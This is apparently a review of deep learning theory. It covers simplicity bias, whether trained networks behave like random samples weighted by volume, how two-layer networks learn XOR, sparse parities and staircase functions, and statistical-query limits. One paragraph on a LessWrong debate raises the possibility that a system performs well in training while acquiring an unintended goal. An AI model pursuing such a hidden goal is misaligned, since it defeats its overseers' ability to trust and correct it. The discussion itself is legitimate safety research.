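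They applied the method to three small convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, using MNIST and images of clothing in ten classes. Among networks that fitted the whole training set, the number at each test accuracy fell so sharply on both sides of the most common accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly find a network with close to that accuracy. SGD's advantage over this accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images.

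That may resolve the disagreement between earlier experiments. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used much larger training sets. It found that typical networks that fit the training data often predict new data at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

Theory also gives a reason to expect this trend. If random weights produce the target function with probability p, guess-and-check tries about 1/p functions on average before it succeeds. By the classical bound for choosing among a finite number of functions, the number of examples needed then grows only with log(1/p). For p = 10⁻¹⁴, a rough calculation gives about 370 examples for an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence. Guessing would still take about 10¹⁴ draws, so gradient descent can be essential for speed even when it adds little accuracy.

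In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how far they could change a trained network's weights in various directions before its predictions changed noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability that random starting weights would land in this region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is far too small to measure by sampling. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than those that predicted new data well. This supports the idea that solutions that generalize well have more volume, but it does not show that SGD finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

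### Which architectures favour simple functions

If the bias comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change it. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving networks random weights and measuring the complexity of their outputs over a grid of inputs. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and with weight scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low even in deep networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, and width had no effect.

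They also built a network from fixed sine waves so that random weights gave equal emphasis to all frequencies. The functions it produced with random weights looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the result was practically useless on new data. Guess-and-check also failed with it, despite working with an ordinary network, so both methods need an architecture with a suitable bias.

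A bias towards simple functions does not suit a complex target. In another experiment, networks had to add integers and decide whether the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 was below a threshold. Smaller divisors make the label alternate more often. ReLU networks fitted the training data in every version but labelled new inputs well only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the activation's inputs.

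In 2025, Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, had a computer search for better activation functions. They described each function by its heights at about 50 points and adjusted these to improve accuracy on held-out data, retraining the network from new random weights each time. The results varied by task:

- Image classification: the learned functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth curve much like GeLU, which is already in common use.
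- Predicting a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class: the learned functions were clearly more accurate and produced more complex networks.
- Tables of data: on 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap.
- Modular arithmetic: on addition modulo 27, networks with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

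The group also tested joined images of digits and photographs like those described earlier, and ReLU networks again relied on the digits. An activation function chosen for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for this function also used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know in advance which feature they wanted. The experiment shows that both architecture and training time affect which feature a network relies on.

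### When training forgets its starting point

The prior describes a network before training, and its influence could fade as the weights change. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues, the scale of the starting weights changed plain SGD's test accuracy by up to 26.5 percentage points. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this gap almost unchanged. For Adam and Muon, with the same learning rate, the gap was about 4 points.

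When SGD included a penalty on large weights, the penalty's strength multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates predicted how much the starting scale still affected the result better than the number of epochs did. A gap of 17.4 points remained when this product was 0.94, but the gap was below one point at 4.7. The conservation law described earlier helps explain this. In linear networks, gradient flow without a penalty preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, while a penalty of strength λ shrinks that difference by a factor of exp(−2λt).

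Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from these effects during training, not from the initial prior. Their evidence against a purely Bayesian account is strong. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals after each layer, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should hardly change which labels an untrained network predicts. The prior over classifications should therefore be nearly the same at every scale, yet plain SGD reached very different accuracies from one scale to another.

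However, losing the effect of the starting scale does not remove the influence of the architecture. Every network in the comparison had the same parameter-function map, which may favour simple functions throughout training. The experiments also tested the lasting effect of only one property of the starting weights, in one family of networks on one dataset.

### The forum debate

Researchers interested in AI safety also debated these results on the forum LessWrong. In a 2020 post, Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 comparison, presented the work as a possible explanation for why neural networks predict new data well, and called the networks "kind of" Bayesian. A later post, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, starts with the question of why training so often selects a function that works on new data.

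One critic saw little that was Bayesian in the explanation and asked what prior the networks were supposed to have. A defender replied that the prior is uniform over weights, and that the resulting prior over functions was still largely unknown. The claim was only that training gives the same result as weighting each function that fits the data by the volume of weights that produce it, and that this weighting is what sampling from a Bayesian posterior means.

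Peleg and Hein also object that the 2021 comparison relied on infinitely wide networks, which cannot learn features in the limit used there. Mingard and colleagues answer that such networks could also memorise their training data, yet they predict new data nearly as well as ordinary networks. They therefore separate why networks work at all, which they attribute mainly to the prior, from how to improve them, where they expect SGD and feature learning to matter. But the differences of 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment and 26 points in Das and colleagues' are large for mere improvements.

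Scherlis and Belrose favour the volume hypothesis but think its strict Bayesian version is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but training need not sample fairly within each region. Pakman and colleagues question whether volume explains anything by itself, because which solutions predict well depends on the target as well as the network. They consider it more basic that random weights tend to produce simple functions.

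Skalse and others thought the answer mattered for safety because a system could do well in training while acquiring an unintended goal, and the bias of the training procedure would help determine which goal it acquired. One participant pointed out that the theory was far from predicting this, because although functions are easy to rank by frequency, it is hard to rank them by how much learning them would make a network favor a particular thing.

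## Learning XOR, which no linear classifier can solve

A linear rule is either correct or a useful approximation on most of the data discussed so far, but not on XOR. In XOR, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label +1, and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1, so y = x₁x₂. For any linear function w·x + b, the values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do the values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Classifying all four points correctly would require one sum to be positive and the other negative, so a linear classifier gets at most three points right. A two-layer ReLU network can represent the correct rule, and gradient descent has been proven to find it for several kinds of data.

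### The alignment rule on four points

On many datasets, neurons start by turning towards the average of yx. Here that average is

$$\tfrac14\bigl[(1,1) + (-1,-1) - (1,-1) - (-1,1)\bigr] = (0,0)$$

so there is no linear signal to learn first. But a single neuron does not respond to all four points. As derived earlier, while the network's output is close to zero, a neuron with output weight a moves along aD, where D is the average of yx with inactive examples counted as zero. A neuron without a bias is active on one point of each opposite pair, which leaves four cases:

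| Direction of the neuron | Active on | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, ½) |
| Mostly up | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (½, 0) |
| Mostly left | (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, −½) |
| Mostly down | (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | (−½, 0) |

Suppose a neuron with a positive output weight starts pointing right. It moves upwards until it reaches the diagonal through (1, 1). If it went further, it would point mostly up, and D would push it to the right, back to the diagonal. It therefore stays on the diagonal, where the upward and rightward pushes average to (¼, ¼), and grows in that direction. In the same way, a neuron with a positive output weight that starts pointing left ends up pointing at (−1, −1).

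A neuron with a negative output weight moves against D. If it starts pointing right, it moves down to the diagonal through (1, −1), and if it starts pointing left, it moves up to (−1, 1). So neurons with positive output weights settle on one diagonal and those with negative output weights on the other.

The neurons finish turning long before they affect the output. With a balanced start, a neuron that starts out pointing directly to the right reaches the diagonal at about time 1.8, whatever its starting length, and has grown by only 41%. From then on, it grows exponentially at a rate of √2/4, or about 0.35. If its starting length was 10⁻⁶, it reaches length 1 at about time 40.

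### How many neurons XOR needs

One neuron of each kind is enough to compute XOR. With equal strengths, the network's output is

$$\begin{aligned} f(x) &= \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) - \max(0,\,x_1-x_2) - \max(0,\,x_2-x_1)\\ &= |x_1+x_2| - |x_1-x_2| \end{aligned}$$

This equals 2 at the two positive points and −2 at the two negative ones. Everywhere else, it has the same sign as x₁x₂, so the decision boundary is the two coordinate axes.

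A network without bias terms needs at least four neurons to compute XOR. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Grok for You* that three such neurons classify at most 75% of inputs correctly. The output at (1, 1) can be positive only if a neuron with a positive output weight is active there. That neuron is inactive at (−1, −1), so a different one has to make the output positive at that point. The two negative points likewise require two neurons with negative output weights.

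Two neurons are enough if a constant is added to the output, since |x₁ + x₂| − 1 also has the right sign at all four points. The solution is then not unique. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports six types of two-neuron solution among 296 networks successfully trained on XOR with gradient descent.

Being able to represent XOR does not guarantee that training finds it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, studied SGD with a weight penalty on four tight clusters arranged like the XOR points in a space with many dimensions. Each random neuron belongs to one of four equally likely types, depending on the sign of its output weight and the side from which it starts. SGD goes directly to the best classifier only if all four types are present. With K neurons, the probability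 of this is

$$1 - 4\left(\tfrac34\right)^K + 6\left(\tfrac12\right)^K - 4\left(\tfrac14\right)^K$$

which is a simpler form of their expression. For four neurons it is 3/32, or about 9%. In the other cases, SGD settles near a classifier that gets a substantial fraction of inputs wrong. The probability of success rises to 78% for 10 neurons and 98.7% for 20. Extra neurons therefore help even though the final rule needs only four directions.

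### Adding a weak linear coordinate

A network can learn a nonlinear rule first even when a linear rule would work. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) gives each XOR point a third coordinate, Δ for the positive points and −Δ for the negative ones. A plane can then separate the classes, but when Δ is small, the network learns XOR faster than the linear rule.

The alignment rule explains where the switch occurs. The linear neuron, which points along the third axis, is active on both positive points and grows at a rate of Δ/2. A neuron that points at one of them, (1, 1, Δ), is active only on that point and grows at a rate of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The linear neuron grows faster when Δ exceeds √(2/3), about 0.82, which matches the threshold in *Make Haste Slowly*. At Δ = 0.5, the linear neuron grows at 0.25 and the other at 0.375, so the network develops a bent boundary on data that a plane could separate.

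### Finding two relevant coordinates among many

Learning XOR becomes much harder when most coordinates are irrelevant. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Glasgow studied inputs with d coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label, −x₁x₂, depends only on the first two coordinates, and its minus sign swaps the roles of the two diagonals.

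The network has two layers, ReLU activations, and no biases. SGD trains both layers at once, using the logistic loss and a fresh batch of examples at each step. Many earlier proofs that networks learn such rules efficiently relied on changes to the training procedure, such as training one layer at a time or limiting the size of the gradients.

Let θ = 1/(log d)^C for a sufficiently large constant C. The starting weights are small, on a scale set by θ. The theorem requires batches of at least d/θ examples, between 1/θ and d^C neurons, and a learning rate η between d^(−C) and θ. With high probability, the network then reaches, within C log d/η steps, a loss on new inputs that approaches zero as d grows. For η = θ and the smallest batch size, the total number of examples is d times a power of log d.

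Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need about d² examples for the same task. Intuitively, a kernel that treats all coordinates alike has to account for every pair of them, and 1,000 coordinates form 499,500 pairs. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) reports that kernel methods also need on the order of d² examples to beat guessing on XOR-like clusters, while two-layer networks do nearly as well as possible with on the order of d.

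A search through all pairs of coordinates would need only on the order of log d examples, but it requires the rule to depend on two of the given coordinates. This form of SGD works equally well on rotated data. Any method with that property needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, so Glasgow's result is close to the best possible for such methods.

### The phase that finds the signal

With the labels y = x₁x₂ from the worked example, the push on a neuron's first weight is a times the average of yx₁ over the inputs, counting inactive ones as zero. Since x₁² = 1, yx₁ is just x₂. The push therefore depends on how often the neuron is active when x₂ is +1 rather than −1, which in turn depends on the neuron's second weight. While both weights are small compared with the whole vector w,

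$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} \approx \frac{a}{\|w\|\sqrt{2\pi}}\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} \approx \frac{a}{\|w\|\sqrt{2\pi}}\,w_1$$

If a is positive, w₁ + w₂ grows exponentially and w₁ − w₂ shrinks. If a is negative, the reverse happens. So the neurons turn towards the same diagonals as in the four-point example, but more slowly at first because the irrelevant coordinates largely determine when a neuron is active.

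Glasgow calls the part of w along the appropriate diagonal the signal component. At the start, it makes up only about 1/√d of the neuron's length, or 1% when d is 10,000. If |a| equals ‖w‖, the signal component grows exponentially at a rate of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. It takes until about time 11.5 to grow by a factor of 100. When d is a million, it has to grow by a factor of 1,000, which takes until about time 17.3. The time needed grows with log d, which is why log d appears in the number of steps.

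The linear shortcut studied by LaBonte and Muthukumar dominates in this phase because the gradient on its weight does not depend on the weight's current size. This gives the shortcut an early advantage of order √d over the XOR component.

The difficult part of the proof is controlling the errors in this approximation. The network's output is small but not exactly zero, so the neurons still influence one another slightly. A general bound on this influence is of order 1/polylog(d), far larger than a signal of order 1/√d. To tighten it, Glasgow pairs each input with one that has the opposite values of x₁ and x₂ but is otherwise identical, and so has the same label. If the irrelevant coordinates determine whether a neuron is active, it is active on both inputs or neither, and the two inputs' effects on its first two weights nearly cancel. The remaining error is small enough for a substantial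 fraction of the neurons.

After about log d/η steps, for each of the four corners (±1, ±1), at least 10% of neurons have a large signal component pointing towards that corner. The other components, averaged over the network, are still small.

### The phase that amplifies it

Next, the output becomes large and the neurons influence one another strongly. But the output now depends almost entirely on x₁ and x₂, so the irrelevant coordinates barely affect the derivative of the loss and can be ignored in the proof. A neuron that points towards one corner is active on almost all inputs from that corner and almost none from the opposite corner. Its signal component grows at a rate of √2/4 times the size of the loss derivative at its corner, the same factor as in the four-point example.

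This also balances the four corners. The derivative of the logistic loss is largest where y f(x) is smallest. If y f(x) is 1 at one corner and 3 at another, the derivative is 5.7 times as large at the first corner, so the neurons for that corner grow faster until they catch up. This phase takes only about log log d/η steps.

A small fraction of good neurons is enough because SGD trains both layers, so neurons grow exponentially, as in early alignment. Neurons without a strong signal grow no faster than those for the weakest corner. For example, if a good neuron starts at length 1 and a bad one at 0.01, and both grow at the same exponential rate, the bad one has length 0.1 when the good one reaches 10, so it remains negligible.

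If SGD trained only the first layer and left the output weights fixed, the input weights would instead grow at a roughly constant speed. The bad neuron could then reach length 9.01 by the time the good one reaches 10. Glasgow points out that the proof could not rule this out. Such training might still succeed.

### Limits of the proof and later extensions

Glasgow's result does not hold with standard initialisation or for XOR of three or more bits, as Telgarsky notes in the lecture slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*. With standard initialisation, the neurons influence one another from the start of training, which can hide a signal of order 1/√d.

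For three bits, the first phase has nothing to amplify. The label is x₁x₂x₃, so yx₁ = x₂x₃, which is the same for x and −x. A neuron without a bias is active on only one of these two inputs, so the average of x₂x₃ over its active inputs is zero, as it is over all inputs. No two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent this rule. As in the earlier argument about symmetric data, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x. If f had the right sign everywhere, so would this linear function, but no linear function can compute the three-bit rule.

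Adding biases makes the rule possible to represent, but the initial gradient on each relevant weight is then at most of order 1/d, compared with 1/√d for two bits. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) avoids this slow start by changing the data and the loss. Successive inputs come from a random walk instead of independent draws, and the loss depends on the differences between them. If only one coordinate changes and the label changes too, that coordinate must be relevant. A two-layer ReLU network then learns a parity of any fixed number of bits in about d steps.

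The result also covers only inputs made of +1s and −1s, which never come close to the decision boundary. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends it to Gaussian inputs, many of which lie very close to the boundary. With these inputs, signal components grow at different rates in different neurons, so the proof tracks the total strength of each of the four groups, and these totals stay nearly equal.

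Gaussian inputs still require only d polylog(d) examples, but the bound on the loss is much weaker. It shrinks as 1/√(log log d), which is about 0.62 for a million coordinates and still 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. The bound is weak because points near the boundary dominate the loss. The network classifies an input correctly with high probability if the input is at least a fixed distance from the boundary.

Simulations by Braun and Imaizumi suggest that the behaviour also occurs under other conditions. Networks still learned XOR from other input distributions that were symmetric about the four diagonal directions, and from inputs with unequal variances, although the weights then moved less regularly. When the true boundary was a sine wave, however, the network stopped improving after learning a linear approximation. Flipping 5% of the training labels also noticeably reduced test performance.

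### XOR clusters with wrong labels

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can fit every wrong label in its training data and still learn XOR almost perfectly, though at first it predicts new data no better than chance. Researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking".

The inputs have p coordinates and come from four Gaussian clusters of unit variance. The positive clusters have centres μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative ones have centres μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. A small constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. Gradient descent uses all n training examples at every step and trains only the first layer, with the logistic loss. The theorem has these conditions, where C is a large constant:

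- Signal strength: ‖μ‖² is at least Cn^0.51 √p.
- Dimension: p is at least Cn²‖μ‖².
- Noise: the fraction of wrong labels is at most 1/C.
- Training: the learning rate is at most 1/(Cnp), but the starting weights are so small that the first step largely replaces them.
- Width: the network has at least Cn^0.02 neurons.

The conditions on signal strength and dimension together require p to be larger than n⁵. Even if C were 1, with 100 training examples each input would need more than ten billion coordinates. In such a space, any two training inputs are almost perpendicular.

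After one step, each neuron's weights are approximately a multiple of the sum of yx over the examples on which it was active. Because different neurons are active on different examples, their combined output is close to a linear function:

$$f(x) \approx \frac{\alpha}{8n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

where α is the learning rate. On a training example, this sum includes the example's own term, yᵢ‖xᵢ‖², which is about p in size. The other terms are much smaller because the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The output therefore has the same sign as the training label, whether or not that label is correct, and training accuracy is 100%.

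A new input has no such term of its own. A linear classifier of this form gives opposite answers at μ₁ and −μ₁, which have the same correct label, so it is right about half the time on new inputs. No linear rule helps with new data, but the network is linear at first because a linear rule can memorise the training set.

At the start of training, each neuron is by chance active on more examples from one of two opposite clusters than from the other, typically by about √n. Among the neurons that lean towards μ₁, those with positive output weights respond to it more strongly at every step, while the response of those with negative output weights hardly grows. The same happens at the other three centres. From a constant multiple of n^0.01 steps onwards, the network's error on correctly labelled new data is close to zero. The network still fits the wrong training labels, but this barely affects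 the error on new data because the directions that encode individual training examples have little effect on new inputs.

The guarantee ends after √n steps, which is 100 steps for 10,000 examples. The proof requires all training examples to have nearly the same influence on the gradient, and Xu and colleagues could show this only up to that point. Later in training, the wrongly labelled examples could become more influential.

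The stage of chance-level predictions also depends on the strength of the signal. In 2022, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett studied the same kind of data with cluster centres further from the origin. Their network learned the correct rule before it fitted the wrong labels, so stopping early gave perfect accuracy on correctly labelled data. When the signal is weaker, the network memorises the examples before it learns the clusters.

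### Removing the delay

The delay also occurs with standard starting weights and correct labels. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 400 examples, each with 80,000 coordinates. The first two coordinates were +1 or −1 and determined the label, while the others were +0.05 or −0.05. Together, the irrelevant coordinates form a vector ten times as long as the relevant part. The network fitted the training set by the fifth epoch but began to predict new data well only around the 80th.

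They then trained a network with three neurons on the same data. It reached an accuracy of about 75%, the maximum for that size, and its neurons pointed towards three of the four corners. These three directions are enough to identify the plane of the two relevant coordinates, so a larger network that receives the data's projections onto them as input does not have to learn the plane itself. Xu and colleagues proved that a single gradient step then fits the whole training set and brings the error on new data close to zero.

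The proof assumes that the small network has already found three of the four directions, which was observed in experiments but not proved. It does show that the large network can learn XOR without first memorising the data. In this example, the delay comes from the time it takes to find the relevant plane.

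## Parities and staircases, and the limits of gradient descent beyond linear functions

The XOR of two bits is the smallest case of a sparse parity, whose label is the product of k hidden coordinates out of d, each +1 or −1. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, gradient descent can learn the two-bit rule from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of examples it needs rises steeply with k. Other rules with the same number of relevant bits take far fewer examples to learn, because they contain simpler parts that gradient descent can learn first.

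### Why a partly correct guess gets no feedback

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. Two of the three coordinates are right, but the product of label and guess is x₃x₄, which is +1 and −1 equally often. The guess is therefore right half the time, no better than a guess with no correct coordinate. The same holds for any two different sets of coordinates S and T:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{i\in S} x_i \prod_{j\in T} x_j\Bigr] = 0 \quad\text{if } S \neq T$$

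A learner cannot find the right set by improving a wrong one step by step. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the set, since a few examples contain enough information to identify it. With 50 coordinates and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right set.

Gradients contain a weak signal of which bits are relevant. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates this signal for a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. As with XOR, the initial push on weight i is the average of yxᵢ, counting inactive examples as zero. If bit i is relevant, yxᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits; otherwise it is a product of k + 1 bits. Whether most bits are +1 is slightly correlated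 with both products, but more strongly with the shorter one. The push is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for relevant bits and d^(−(k+1)/2) for irrelevant ones, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

The exact values for 31 coordinates show how quickly the signal fades. The last column gives how many examples are needed to make the random error in the average as small as the push on a relevant weight.

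| Relevant bits | Push on a relevant weight | Push on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | about 81,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.00006 | about 6.5 million |

In general, the number of examples needed to see the signal grows as d^(k−1).

### The cost in statistical queries

This difficulty becomes a lower bound for a whole class of algorithms in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. The learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and the label and receives the function's average over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is an average of this kind, so the bound applies to gradient descent on any architecture if the gradients contain errors of that size.

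The bound for parities holds because different parities are uncorrelated. Since the label is either +1 or −1, a query can give information about the hidden set only through the correlation between the label and some function g(x) with values between −1 and 1. The squares of g's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so a query answered with zero rules out at most 1/τ² sets. With 100 coordinates and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets. If τ is 0.01, the learner needs at least 1.7 billion queries. For a fixed tolerance and fixed k, the number of queries needed grows as dᵏ.

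The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which finds a noise-free parity in polynomial time by treating each example as a linear equation. This requires access to individual examples. Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fraction of labels are wrong, and researchers believe any algorithm then needs a number of steps whose exponent grows with k.

The bound also assumes worst-case errors, while the errors in SGD come from random sampling. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) regard the bound as a useful guide to gradient descent rather than an exact limit, and cite work showing that computing several gradients on the same batch can do better than queries that only measure correlations.

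### Networks that come close to the limit

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They used 10, 20 or 30 coordinates, 2 to 4 relevant bits and new examples at every step. The 15 main network configurations included two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and single neurons with a wave-shaped response. They combined these with three loss functions, three kinds of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates brought at least 5 of 25 runs to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps, though transformers and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16.

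The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a multiple of k. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if the network were searching at random, even though the abrupt rise resembles the end of such a search. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw, and adding neurons beyond a certain width did not shorten it.

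The prior over functions does not explain SGD's success either. With standard architectures and starting weights, the probability that a random network is noticeably correlated with a given sparse parity is exponentially small in d, so guess-and-check would be far slower than SGD was here.

Instead, the networks made steady progress that the loss did not reveal. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau, and this measure distinguished learning a parity from training on random labels. Barak and colleagues explain the pattern with an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions. Each function receives its own block of coordinates, which contains one relevant bit, and all the weights start at 1. Under gradient flow with the linear loss −y f(x), the weights on irrelevant bits never move, and the weight w on each relevant bit follows

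$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

This is the same kind of growth that keeps deep networks near their first saddle point. With k = 4 and blocks of 100 coordinates, w would become infinite at time 0.5. At first, the 99 irrelevant bits in each block outweigh the relevant one. The error falls below 49% only when w reaches about 4.9, at time 0.48. The network's accuracy therefore stays close to chance for about 96% of the time before w would become infinite, although w grows throughout.

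Their theorem for ordinary ReLU networks covers much less than the experiments. It requires an even k, an odd d, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches of order dᵏ log d, which are large enough to reveal the relevant coordinates in a single step. No proof covers the ReLU networks that succeeded with small batches. The number of steps also grew faster with d when d was larger, so the results for up to 30 coordinates may not extend to much larger inputs.

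### How one term exposes the next

Consider the rule

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The last term of the staircase function y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a three-bit parity, but the function is much easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ alone. The average of yx₁ is 1, so gradient descent finds x₁ immediately. The average of yx₂ over all inputs is zero. But a neuron with a large positive weight on x₁ is active mainly when x₁ = 1, and on those inputs y = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so the average of yx₂ is 1. Once the neuron has a large weight on x₂ too, it is active mainly when both bits are 1. On those inputs y = 2 + x₃, so gradient descent can find x₃ as well.

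If the rule is x₁x₂x₃ alone, nothing leads a neuron to depend on x₁. Even if a neuron happened to be active only when x₁ = 1, the rule on those inputs would be the two-bit parity x₂x₃, which has no linear signal.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named such rules staircases in *The staircase property*. They trained a five-layer residual ReLU network, 40 neurons wide, on inputs of 30 bits. The network learned a ten-term staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms from shortest to longest. With the same settings, it made no progress when the whole rule was the staircase's last term, a parity of ten bits. Their proof covers a different procedure, which trains sparse networks of quadratic neurons one layer and one neuron at a time.

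A year later, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, determined almost exactly which rules a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. The inputs are uniformly random bits, and the rule depends on a fixed number of them. The network is in the mean-field regime, where it is very wide but its weights still change substantially during training. It can learn a rule from this few examples only if the rule's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two coordinates. The condition is also sufficient, except for a set of coefficients of measure zero.

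For other rules, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap: the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, when the terms are in the best order. They conjecture that SGD on a rule with leap L needs about

$$d^{\max(L-1,\;1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4, so with 100 coordinates it would take on the order of a million steps. Adding the term x₁x₂ to the rule lowers the leap to 2 and the number of steps to the order of a hundred. A longer rule can therefore be far easier to learn than one of its parts.

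In a simulation with 100 coordinates, they trained 300 neurons on a rule with four terms, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. The error fell in four stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of coordinates, as in the saddle-to-saddle dynamics described earlier. The proof is narrower than the conjecture, covering only Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks with smooth activations, a representative class of rules and a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time. It shows successive plateaus only when each leap is at least as large as the last.

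Learning a staircase efficiently requires learning it in sequence. According to Joshi and colleagues, a learner needs on the order of d queries for a four-term staircase if it can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. If it has to choose them all in advance, which roughly corresponds to taking a single gradient step, it needs on the order of d⁴.

These figures are for the squared loss, and the choice of loss can matter when the label takes more than two values. Joshi and colleagues give the example

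$$y = x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_4 + x_1x_3x_4 + x_2x_3x_4$$

No single bit is correlated with y, and learning the rule with the squared loss takes order d³ queries. But y equals 4 only when all four bits are +1, so the relevant bits can be identified directly from the examples with large labels. The gradient of the squared loss is linear in y, so it cannot isolate those examples. The gradient of the absolute error |f(x) − y| depends on whether y is above or below the prediction, and learning with this loss takes only order d queries. Switching to the absolute error does not help with a parity, because any function of a label that is always +1 or −1 is linear in that label.

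### What fixed features cannot learn cheaply

Networks that learn their features also need fewer examples to learn the staircase than linear models over fixed features, which include networks in the kernel regime. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on uniformly random bits, any such linear model needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or the three-term staircase. A model with fixed features cannot use the first term to find the others. A two-layer network that learns its features needs only on the order of d examples for the staircase. With 1,000 coordinates, and ignoring constants, that means thousands of examples instead of billions.

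The gap can be exponential if the relevant bits can be identified from the inputs alone. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) draws half of the inputs uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, and the rest are random. Since k is odd, the label in that half equals the common value of the relevant bits. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole distribution, while an irrelevant bit has none.

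The first gradient step uses this correlation to give many neurons nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and very small weights on the others, so they respond to the sum of the relevant bits. The parity depends only on this sum, alternating between +1 and −1 as the sum increases, and the output layer can build that zigzag from neurons that switch on at different values of the sum.

A linear rule can also use the correlation, but only up to a point. Copying one relevant bit gives the right label 75% of the time, because it is always right on the second half of the inputs and right by chance on half of the first. For N fixed features with values between −1 and 1 and a weight vector no longer than B, Daniely and Malach proved that at least one choice of the relevant bits leaves a hinge loss of at least

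$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt{N}\,B}{2^k\sqrt2}$$

provided that d is at least 16k. With k = 50, a million features and weights of length 1,000, the subtracted term is less than one billionth. Only a number of features or a weight length exponential in k would help.

The guarantee for the network is weak in practice. The proof assumes gradients computed over the entire distribution rather than a sample, one large first step followed by small ones, and k no larger than about the tenth root of d. Even if all the hidden constants were 1, the error bound for three bits would fall below 100% only with more than 40 million neurons and 10¹⁶ coordinates.

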